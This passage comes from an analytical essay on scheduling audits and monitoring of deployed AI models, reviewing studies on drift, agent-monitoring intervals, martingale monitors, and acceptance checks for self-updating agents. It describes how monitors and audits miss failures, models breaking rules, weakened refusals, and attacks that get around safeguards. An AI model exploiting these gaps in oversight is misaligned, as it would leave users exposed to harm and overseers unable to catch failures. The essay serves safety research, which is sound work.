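| Unrecorded movement in a week | Time until the uncertainty reaches 0.20 SD | Best interval, h* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 SD (low end) | 21 weeks | 7.7 weeks |
| 0.086 SD (best estimate) | 5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 0.180 SD (high end) | 1 week | 1.8 weeks |

The best interval varies less than the horizon because the formula for h* contains a square root. In the last row, the best interval is also longer than the horizon. An error of 0.20 SD would cost 4,000 dollars a week, so with these figures it is cheaper to tolerate some out-of-date evidence than to pay 5,000 dollars for an evaluation every week.

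The short formula is accurate enough for micro1. With 200 interviews in a batch, R is about 0.004, and the full formula gives 3.6 weeks instead of 3.7. The short formula could be badly wrong for a rare safety failure. Suppose a model complies with 0.4 percent of harmful requests, an audit uses 1,000 of them, and the true rate moves by about 0.05 percentage points a week. The sampling error of one audit is 0.2 points, and drift would take 16 weeks to add as much variance. An auditor would need the full formula here. It gives a shorter interval because several noisy audits close together can be combined into one better estimate.

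The loss term is a more serious obstacle because the formula weights overestimates and underestimates equally. When there is a limit on harmful compliance, overestimating the rate may lead to an unnecessary rollback, while underestimating it leaves a dangerous model in service. Nobody has worked out a realistic k for that case.

### Drift that comes in steps

Most of the change in the index came in three steps, around the April release, in late May, and around the releases in late July, whereas the model assumes that drift consists of many small movements. The biggest shift, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. When Zhang and Esposito also left out the changes between 9 May and 1 June, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero.

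They give three possible explanations for the late-May step and cannot tell which is right. Someone may have changed a setting that was not in the code records. The provider of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. Or the interviews may have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May.

The estimate of zero should be read with some caution, because removing the largest movement after looking at the data would lower almost any estimate of drift, and the upper limit was still 0.151 SD a week. But the difference between smooth drift and steps matters a great deal to an auditor. If steps of 0.34 SD, up or down, happen at random once every 16 weeks on average, they add about as much variance per week as smooth drift of 0.086 SD.

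| Time since the last evaluation | Smooth drift: chance that reliability has moved by at least 0.2 SD | Steps: chance that at least one step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Practically zero | 0.9% |
| 2 weeks | 10% | 12% |
| 5 weeks | 30% | 27% |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 53% |

Since h* depends only on the variance, 3.7 weeks would be about right on average for both smooth drift and stepwise change. The horizon is harder to interpret if change comes in steps, because a result can be badly out of date the next morning or still exactly right after three months, and an auditor cannot tell which from its age alone. With smooth drift, the auditor can rely on a result for at least a few days.

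Critical failures, such as a lost connection or sound that never matched the picture, seem to have changed more gradually. The adjusted rate started at 2.8 percent of interviews, peaked at 6.3 percent in early May and fell to 2.5 percent by August. The unrecorded movement was about 0.76 percentage points a week. After twelve weeks without an evaluation, the uncertainty would be 2.9 points, compared with a full range of about four points during the study. Critical failures are the measure that most resembles a safety failure, but their data are the most doubtful, because mismatched sound and picture accounted for 73 percent of them and a fault in the recording system may have caused some of these mismatches.

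### Evaluations that lead to no repair

Zhang and Esposito also prove that an evaluation is worth nothing to a company that would make the same repairs whatever the score, because it adds cost without changing the agent's reliability. The best number of evaluations for such a company is zero, so the formula for h* does not apply.

More repair capacity does not always make evaluation more valuable. In one example, exactly one of two suspected faults is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. The real fault would cost 10, and each repair costs 1.

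| Repairs the company can make | Average gain without an evaluation | Gain with an evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A company needs to know which of two faults is real if it can make only one repair. If it can make both, it can fix the problem without knowing, and the evaluation only saves it an unnecessary repair.

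micro1 received new results every two weeks but changed the production version only three times in five months. Critical failures rose for about six weeks after the April release before they began to fall. This may mean that the company was shorter of repairs than of information, though a policy of saving up changes for a few large releases would look the same. In either case, weekly evaluations would probably not have helped much.

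Evaluation may have been more useful before release. Reviewers gave a test version of the agent an average overall rating of 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May, but the rating had dropped to 2.9 by the end of June. Engineers were experimenting with how the agent reconnects after a lost connection, and the bad version never reached production. There is no record of whether the ratings influenced the engineers. The nine detailed scores barely changed as the overall rating fell, so a checklist without an overall rating would not have shown the decline.

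The improvement in production might also have happened without any evaluations, since every part of the service was evaluated and there was nothing to compare it with. Complaints, which safety auditors can seldom count on, give some independent evidence that the improvement was real. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

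For a safety audit, a repair could be a rollback, a new filter, or a customer's decision to stop using the model. Audits protect people only if someone is able and willing to take one of these steps. Even daily audits would not protect anyone if the provider kept serving the model regardless of the results and its customers had no alternative.

### An audit whose subject disappears

micro1 could at least keep evaluating its own agent. For most of the models in the startup investment test that Facchini reported in November 2026, this was no longer possible after a year.

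The test combines founders' names and universities in 216 profiles. With 25 repetitions of each, one run takes 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, exactly a year later, and on 18 and 19 October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls over 13 months.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 |
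| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | OpenAI still served it in October 2026, but plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 |

Three of the four models were retired within nine months. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, so an audit can still be accepted after the model it describes has been retired. Advance notice of retirement doesn't prevent this, because the longest notice promised for an ordinary model by any of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined was six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months but gave three for the models in the table.

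The surviving model, GPT-4.1, gave different results after a year. Facchini estimated nine effects of a founder's background on the amount invested. The advantage of having attended an elite university (such as Harvard rather than the University of Utah) fell from 0.47 to 0.37 SD, and the advantage of a French name over a white American one disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but after correction for multiple tests, and with only 36 founder names, no single effect had clearly changed.

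A modest change can alter an audit's result if the audit has a limit. Suppose a rule required the advantage of an elite university to stay below 0.40 SD. On Facchini's estimates, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026, although it favoured the same founders both times.

The direction of that bias was the most lasting result. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across models from five providers, though the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 SD. When Facchini tried six models on six different pitches, the effect was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The form of the bias could also change. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities more often than others by 7 percentage points, and its successor did so by 33. Among founders who were funded, however, the gap in the amount received fell from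 about 30,400 euros to 9,400, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have seen a large improvement.

An old audit can therefore be a good reason to look for the same problem in a newer model, but it is a poor guide to the problem's size. The study provides no evidence on whether a clean result carries over to a successor, because nearly every model had the bias it examined. For safety audits, which mostly aim to show that something is absent, whether a clean result carries over is the more important question.

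Facchini is cautious about what caused the change in GPT-4.1. The prompts were identical in both years, but there is no record in the 2025 responses of which model answered, and no billing record survives. Even with that information, no one could tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had changed its servers or settings or replaced the model behind the name. Without access to the provider's records, an auditor can establish that the answers changed but not why.

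The study also shows how easily ordinary variation can be mistaken for drift. In September 2026, the elite advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.27 to 0.42 SD between the first and second halves of a single run. Five weeks later, a full run gave 0.17. An auditor who had tested the model once on each date might have concluded that it had changed, when it may only be unstable. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear rise from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, but with only one repeat per model, Facchini cannot say whether the model really changed. Anyone who wants to estimate a drift rate should first run the same test several times within a few days, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

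### Calendars tested inside a single agent's work

Neither of these studies compared one schedule with another. Two other studies from 2026 did, over much shorter periods.

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) gave an agent with fixed weights 26 notes about a simulated world. All the notes were true at the start, but paths later closed, and settings and prices changed, without the agent being told. At each of 2,000 steps, the agent could either work on a task or recheck a note. When it never rechecked, it succeeded on 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3 percent of those that relied on one that had become false.

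With at most 12 recheck actions per hundred steps, three simple schedules did about equally well. Success was 61.4 percent with rechecks at fixed times, 60.8 percent with rechecks at random, and 61.9 percent with a policy that rechecked as eagerly as the limit allowed. The researchers' own method, ERRAND, reached 71.9 percent by estimating what each recheck was worth. If s is the probability that a note is false, a is the loss from using a false note and b is the loss from ignoring a true one, the value of knowing is

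min{s·a, (1 − s)·b}

If a = 10 and b = 5, a recheck is worth 0.2 when the note has a 2 percent chance of being false, 3.3 when the chance is one in three, and 0.25 when it is 95 percent. When the agent is nearly certain whether the note is true, it can use or ignore the note without rechecking.

Wu and colleagues then varied, over a tenfold range, how fast facts changed in a second simulated world. One schedule set its rechecks by how long each kind of fact usually stays true. It succeeded 68.3 percent of the time when facts changed at about the rate it was set for, but only 46.7 percent when they changed much faster. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5 and 69.7 percent. In the first world, the eager policy with no limit on rechecks spent 70.7 percent of its steps on them and still did 4.5 points worse than ERRAND with its limit of 12.

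The collapse of that calendar is a warning for auditors, who would also be guessing the rate of change. ERRAND's success is harder to transfer to audits. Its largest loss, 13 points, came when the researchers replaced its calibrated probabilities with uncalibrated ones, and an auditor with no recorded safety failures has no data for calibration. The agent also discovered many changes during its work, without extra checks, because it ran into closed paths and wrong prices. Weakened refusals rarely show up this way. In the simulation, the facts changed while the model stayed fixed, and a direct recheck settled whether a note was true. An audit of a drifting model can't guarantee such a definite answer.

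In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a second model read coding agents' recent steps at regular intervals and give them advice as they worked. The agents had to fix 300 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark. Without monitoring, an agent based on GPT-5-mini fixed 145 and failed on 155. The researchers then reran it on both groups of bugs, with checks every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

Frequent checks helped the AI system fix bugs it had failed to fix before. It fixed 37 of these 155 bugs with checks every 3 steps, but only 22 with checks every 15. For bugs it had already fixed, the interval made little difference. It succeeded at least 88 percent of the time at every setting, and checking every 15 steps instead of every 3 used about a third less computing. This suggests that runs in trouble should be checked more often than runs that are going well.

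The researchers grouped the runs by the outcome of one earlier run, which weakens the comparison. Some of the 155 failures were probably bad luck, and the agent might have fixed those bugs on a second attempt without help. The difference between 3 and 15 steps is still informative, but the 22 successes with the sparsest checks do not measure the effect of monitoring. A monitor also has no way to identify a run's group in advance.

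Cadence, the researchers' own monitor, adjusts the interval between checks during the run. It first checks after 5 steps. If the agent is doing reasonably well, Cadence lengthens the interval by 2 steps, up to 20. If the agent is in serious trouble, Cadence rejects the proposed step and resets the interval to 5. The next table compares Cadence with monitoring at fixed intervals, using the same kinds of intervention, for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

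| Schedule | Bugs fixed | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 |

The adaptive schedule did as well as checking every 5 steps, with about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every 3 steps may have been slightly better than the adaptive schedule, though the difference could easily be chance. The main advantage of adapting was therefore that it needed fewer checks. A short fixed interval could work just as well for an auditor who can easily run more tests, and it would be simpler to run.

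Wang and colleagues measured whether agents fixed bugs, not whether they behaved safely. Their monitor had access to every step, and signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating a failed attempt, often appeared well before the end of a run. An adaptive schedule would suit a safety failure that appears in a single update less well, because a series of good results would have lengthened the interval just before the failure.

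More frequent checks also would not have prevented many of the remaining failures. The researchers examined 284 runs that failed under Cadence for reasons other than running out of steps. In 23 of them, the agent finished before the first check. In 141, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in 120 the agent did not properly carry out correct advice.

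## Auditing by calendar, by event or continuously

The monitors in those experiments could read every step of an agent's work. People responsible for a model in daily use usually have coarser options, such as auditing it on fixed dates, auditing it when something changes, or watching some signal continuously.

### What each trigger assumes

A *calendar audit* takes place at fixed intervals, whatever has happened since the last one. It suits failures that can begin at any moment. An *event-triggered audit* follows a change or an incident, as an aircraft inspection follows a lightning strike. It works only if failures begin at events and someone tells the auditor about them. *Continuous monitoring* tracks a signal, such as a sample of the model's answers, without a break. It works only if a failure alters the signal and someone can act on the alarm in time.

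The next table compares them for the model in the earlier cost example, which fails 0.5 times a year and costs 500,000 dollars to audit. Assume that 90 percent of its failures come from updates that the developer records. The rest come from unrecorded changes, such as new server settings, and survive later updates. The developer releases six updates a year and retires the model after two years. Each audit finds every failure in whatever it tests.

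| When the developer audits | Audits a year | Share of time in a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| The live service every 27 days | 13.5 | 1.9% |
| Each new version before release | 6 | 4.8% |
| Each new version before release, and the live service every 85 days | 10.3 | 0.6% |
| Each new version before release, and the live service on the same day | 6, each larger | 0.4% |

Testing only new versions catches nine in ten failures before they reach users. But the model spends more than twice as long in a failed state as it does under calendar audits alone, because the remaining failures last until the model is retired. If only half of all failures came from recorded updates, the model would spend 21 percent of its time in a failed state instead of 4.8 percent.

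Adding infrequent scheduled audits solves most of the problem. The 85-day interval is the cheapest for the 0.05 failures a year that updates do not cause. Testing the live service at each update works about as well, but only while updates keep coming. A developer could therefore audit the live service at every update or after 85 days, whichever comes first, much as airlines schedule inspections by both flight cycles and days.

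Nobody has measured the 90 percent figure, and it could be far too high. At the recruitment company micro1, the largest change in the agent's reliability came seven weeks after the last recorded release.

### Current rules and proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, with some audits scheduled by calendar, some triggered by events and some continuous. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses audits by a team that reports to the company's own board. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out what Anthropic has promised to do.

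| | Calendar | Event | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Governance, safety culture and security, once or twice a year | Training runs, releases and incidents | API behaviour, settings and patterns of use |
| Gomez and colleagues | Yearly as a baseline, and every three or six months for the highest-risk areas or after serious incidents | Rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks | Automated auditing alongside the periodic kind |
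| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, and an outside review of procedures about once a year | A separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks | A plan to have AI analyse logs of all critical AI development |

These intervals are based on the pace of change and the burden of auditing, not on a measured failure rate, drift rate or warning interval. Gomez and colleagues start from the custom in other industries of auditing high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three. They consider this too slow for much of AI, because the computing power used in training doubles about every six months and major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a model could have three successors before its next yearly audit. They also rate how quickly audit findings go out of date as high for tests of models, medium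 for the systems around them and low for governance, but they don't base these ratings on numbers.

Their six to eight weeks for a rapid review may suit a breakdown in governance, but it is far too long for a failed safeguard. The longest fault that Anthropic described in 2025 lasted 30 days from start to correction.

Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of checks to how fast each part of the system changes. They say that the impact on risk and the uncertainty should also affect the timing, but they give no method for combining these factors. The failure rate depends on both how often a part changes and the chance that each change causes a failure. A setting that changes daily, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure each time, adds about 0.004 failures a year. A retraining that happens twice a year, with a 1 in 20 chance each time, adds 0.1, so the less frequent change needs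 more attention.

They would also tie each certificate to a model version, a safety configuration and a way of deploying the model, and downgrade it automatically after any material change. This would prevent a certificate from staying valid after the model it describes has changed, as can happen with New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools. But they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new certificate.

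In practice, the interval can depend on how long careful evaluations take. Anthropic's earlier policy required evaluations of dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that it did this to avoid rushed work of lower quality. In effect, it accepted a longer interval to get a higher detection probability. By the earlier formula for independent misses, even if the unhurried evaluations found every dangerous capability, the change would shorten the average time to detection only if the rushed ones found less than two thirds. The company may well have been right, but it published no estimate of either probability.

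The current policy's off-cycle analyses depend on whether a model is more capable or riskier in certain ways than its predecessors. An update that weakened a publicly deployed model's refusals without making it more capable would not meet the condition for such models. The system card Anthropic publishes with each new model may report such a change if the release tests detect it.

An interval calculation also needs a limit on acceptable risk, and most companies have not set a usable one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores describe the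 written policies of 2025, and a company may do more or less than its policy says.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves companies considerable freedom. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs the code must assign responsibility for checking that its risk controls are adequate and have the results reported to its board, but can decide how to organise the work.

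### Changes that nobody reports

Event triggers appeal to developers, who know when they will release an update, can test it first, and waste no audits on months when nothing happens. The dispute is about how many failures have causes other than updates.

An outside auditor hears only about events that someone has noticed, considered relevant and passed on. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but the company would still decide which changes to mention. A definition of "material change" that focused on new models could easily have left out the routine traffic change that worsened one of Anthropic's faults in August 2025.

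A simple test can detect some of these unrecorded changes so that they trigger an audit. The hourly checks of 189 access points in 2025 looked only for changes in a model's output, which takes far less work than judging whether the model is safe. If a test of this kind caught 80 percent of the unrecorded changes in the example above, and each alarm led at once to a full audit, the share of time in a failed state would drop from 4.8 percent to about 1 percent without any scheduled audits.

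Some failures begin without any change to the system. When someone discovers a new way around a model's refusals, its weights, settings and software stay the same, so neither a release date nor a test for changed output reveals the problem. Misuse can also develop quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still directed the operations, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A calendar audit can reveal a new method of attack only if it tests for that method. Incident reports and samples of real conversations are more likely to reveal new methods.

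### A running monitor against a fixed schedule

An older experiment in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) directly compared continuous monitoring with a schedule. In a flight simulator, a plane used a camera to steer along a runway, and a learned model estimated its distance from the centre line. The camera could degrade, or the plane could move to an airport that was not in the model's training data.

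Their monitor trains a small network to tell recent images from older ones. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and it is right half the time. After n guesses, of which S are correct, the monitor's score is

M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

A correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The average of the two is 1, so the expected score stays the same while the network is only guessing. Mathematicians call such a sequence of scores a *martingale*. The chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. If the images do change, the network begins to guess correctly, and 13 correct guesses in a row raise the alarm.

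Frequent separate tests keep producing false alarms, whereas the martingale score limits the chance of even one over the monitor's whole life.

Hindy and colleagues then introduced changes at random moments over 1,000 rounds of operation. One system repaired only what its monitors had detected, by replacing the camera or retraining the model. The other made both repairs on a fixed schedule.

| Average gap between changes | Gap between scheduled repairs | Crashes with monitors | Crashes with schedule | Prediction error with monitors | Prediction error with schedule |
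|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 100 rounds | 0 | 5.6 | 0.259 | 0.301 |
| 100 rounds | 50 rounds | 0 | 3.8 | 0.281 | 0.248 |
| 50 rounds | 50 rounds | 0 | 3.5 | 0.377 | 0.378 |

The crashes are roughly what the theory of warning intervals would predict. A change could lead to a crash within 45 rounds. The monitors took about 15 rounds on average to detect a degraded camera and 22 to detect a new airport, which left time for a repair. Repairs every 50 or 100 rounds often came too late. Repairs every 20 rounds might also have prevented the crashes, but the researchers did not test that schedule. The experiment therefore shows that the schedules tested were too slow for this plane, but it provides little evidence about monitors and schedules in general. The more frequent schedule even produced a smaller prediction error in the second row, where it repaired the system twice as often as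 changes occurred.

A monitor of this kind detects changes whether or not they are dangerous. Requests to a language model vary with the news and the school year, and a monitor that compared old requests with new ones would raise an alarm each time. It would be more useful to monitor whether the model still meets the safety requirement.

Suppose a model normally complies with 0.4 percent of harmful requests, and a failure raises the rate to 5 percent. A monitor can watch for the failure by keeping a score that starts at 1. Each time the model complies with or refuses a harmful request, the monitor multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome at the failed rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. Compliance multiplies the score by 12.5, and a refusal multiplies it by 0.954. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent as long as the normal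 rate holds.

| Harmful compliance after the failure | Harmful requests before the alarm, on average | Harmful answers among them | Time at 1,000 harmful requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 70 | 3 or 4 | Less than 2 hours |
| 1.5%, with the score adjusted to this rate | About 600 | 9 | About 14 hours |

With monthly audits, a failure that raised compliance to 5 percent would last 15 days on average and produce about 750 harmful answers. The monitor does better because its timing depends on the number of harmful requests, so it reacts faster when a failure is doing more harm.

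The calculation assumes that something can recognise harmful requests and answers. If a filter could do this reliably and immediately, the developer would use it to block the answer. A monitor is most useful when recognition is too slow or expensive to run before each reply, for instance when a larger model reads a sample of conversations afterwards. If it reads only one conversation in a hundred, the two hours become a week. Harm that the larger model does not recognise would never raise the score.

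### Checking an update before it takes effect

An audit prompted by an update does the most good before the release. An *acceptance check* determines whether a change may take effect. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed one in *DoppelVet* for agents that improve themselves by saving notes or rewriting their own programs.

Such agents often keep an update if it helps them complete a task, but updates that help equally can differ in safety. In one simulated world, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. With each of four updates, the agent reached it in five steps and earned the same reward, but with two of them it disturbed the sushi. A rule based only on the reward and the number of steps would treat all four updates alike, whatever its threshold.

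DoppelVet starts with a proposed update and searches for another update that gets exactly the same reward and number of steps but visibly behaves differently. It runs both from the same saved state. A language model compares the two runs twice, with a different run shown first each time, and scores how risky the proposed update is. DoppelVet averages the two scores. It can accept the update, reject it or make no decision. If it makes no decision or finds no suitable alternative, the agent stays as it was.

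Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updating in these simulated worlds. They switched off later monitoring and rollback so that only the acceptance check could affect the results. In Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, an earlier method, four critics judge each update without comparing it with an alternative.

| Acceptance check | Programs that accepted a harmful update | Programs that degraded at some point | Programs still degraded at the end |
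|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | 12.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

The first column counts programs rather than updates. If the risk was the same in every round, the chance of accepting a harmful update fell from about 6 percent to 0.09 percent per round.

The table also shows why finding failures later is a poor substitute. Under the original rule, 141 programs degraded at some point, but only 36 were still degraded after ten rounds. An audit at the end would have missed about three quarters of the 141, because later updates had already undone the damage. In a deployed model, that damage could have included harmful answers to users. A harmful update that stays can also affect later ones, since the agent builds on what it has kept.

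An acceptance check changes the failure rate L, so it also affects how often audits are needed afterwards. By the square-root rule, cutting L by a factor of 70 would make the best audit interval more than eight times as long, but an owner should not count on such a gain outside a simulated world. When Duan and colleagues used DoppelVet to choose which notes a customer-service agent should keep, the agent broke its rules in 34 of 176 conversations instead of 40, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The same proportional drop in L would lengthen the best interval by only 8 percent.

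The comparison may also matter less as the models that judge the updates improve. In the simulated worlds, Claude Opus 5 ranked a harmful update as riskier than a safe one 99.4 percent of the time without DoppelVet and 99.6 percent with it. The gain was larger in the customer-service conversations, where the figure rose from 89.5 to 93.7 percent.

Acceptance checks can also block safe updates. DoppelVet let through only about 90 percent of them. A check that compares each version only with the one before may also approve a long series of small losses, and this risk grows with the number of updates. If every update raises harmful compliance by 0.01 percentage points, no test of practical size will detect a single step. But a model that started at 0.4 percent will reach a 1 percent limit after 60 updates, which takes less than two weeks at a rate of 430 updates in 90 days. The developer should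 therefore also compare new versions with the fixed limit and with an old reference version.

Later audits should use different questions or methods, to look for failures that the acceptance check missed.

### When no audit is good enough

Reliability-centered maintenance requires a redesign when a failure affects safety and no maintenance task makes it acceptably unlikely. If the failure only costs money, redesign is optional.

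Some failures of AI models seem to fall under this rule. No realistic audit schedule works for a heavily used model if the first harmful answer causes most of the damage, or if the warning period is shorter than the time a rollback takes.

Redesign can mean changing how people use a model as well as how it works. One option is to freeze the weights, which removes the failures that updates cause. A frozen model still needs audits, because server software, stored memories and new methods of attack can still cause failures.

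Staged release reduces how many people a bad update can reach. At 1,000 harmful requests a day, a model that complies with 5 percent of them gives 50 harmful answers daily. If only 1 percent of users have the update, it gives one every two days. The smaller group also provides less evidence, so the monitor described above would need about a week to collect its 70 harmful requests.

Limited permissions reduce the harm from each failure. An agent that can prepare a payment but not send it gives a person the chance to stop a wrong one. If this cuts the expected loss a hundredfold, the cheapest audit interval becomes ten times as long. But the agent is less useful, and the person has to read what it prepares.

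Automatic shutdown shortens the response from hours or days to seconds, which helps when the warning is brief. But it depends on a reliable alarm, and a false alarm cuts off everyone who uses the service. Switching to an older model with fewer permissions would often be better than shutting down completely.

AI developers have found it hard to bind themselves to a redesign rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came close to one, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the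 pace. Aircraft manufacturers face less of this pressure because a regulator can refuse to approve any aircraft that does not meet the rule.

### The price of standing still

Behdin and colleagues object that a frozen model is not a safe default, because as the world changes, the model either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. In a small simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a controller with fixed settings failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They also cite commercial results from continual learning. It allowed Cursor's code-completion model to show 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft earned over 30 million dollars more a year after it let its system for matching drivers and riders learn in service.

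These gains all come from tasks with quick feedback, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or a driver completes a ride. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to such cases, where a trustworthy signal remains available after release. A model's refusals usually lack such a signal, so continual learning can improve the visible part of a model's work while changes to its safeguards go unnoticed. The objection still matters because safeguards also go out of date, and a filter that nobody updates will not detect next year's attacks.

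How often to update is then a balance between two kinds of failure. Let a be the number of serious new attacks that people discover each year, and suppose that each update closes those found so far. With m evenly spaced updates a year, an attack works for 1/(2m) years on average. Let r be the chance that an update causes a hidden failure, and h the average time before an audit finds it. The share of time in a failed state is roughly

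a/(2m) + r·m·h

and it is lowest when

m = √(a/(2rh))

The figures below assume one new attack every two years, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an update causes a failure, and audits every 90 days, so h is 45 days.

| Updates a year | Failed because of new attacks | Failed because of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| 45 (the best number) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,744 (Cursor's pace) | Close to 0% | 19% | 19% |

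All three inputs are guesses, and if new attacks were a hundred times as common, the best number of updates would be ten times as high. The formula also leaves out the other reasons for updating. But it shows that updating very rarely and updating very often can both be unsafe, and that the best number depends on how well the developer tests each update. If an acceptance check stopped nine out of ten harmful updates, the best number would rise from 45 to about 142 a year, and the model would spend about 0.35 percent of its time in a failed state.
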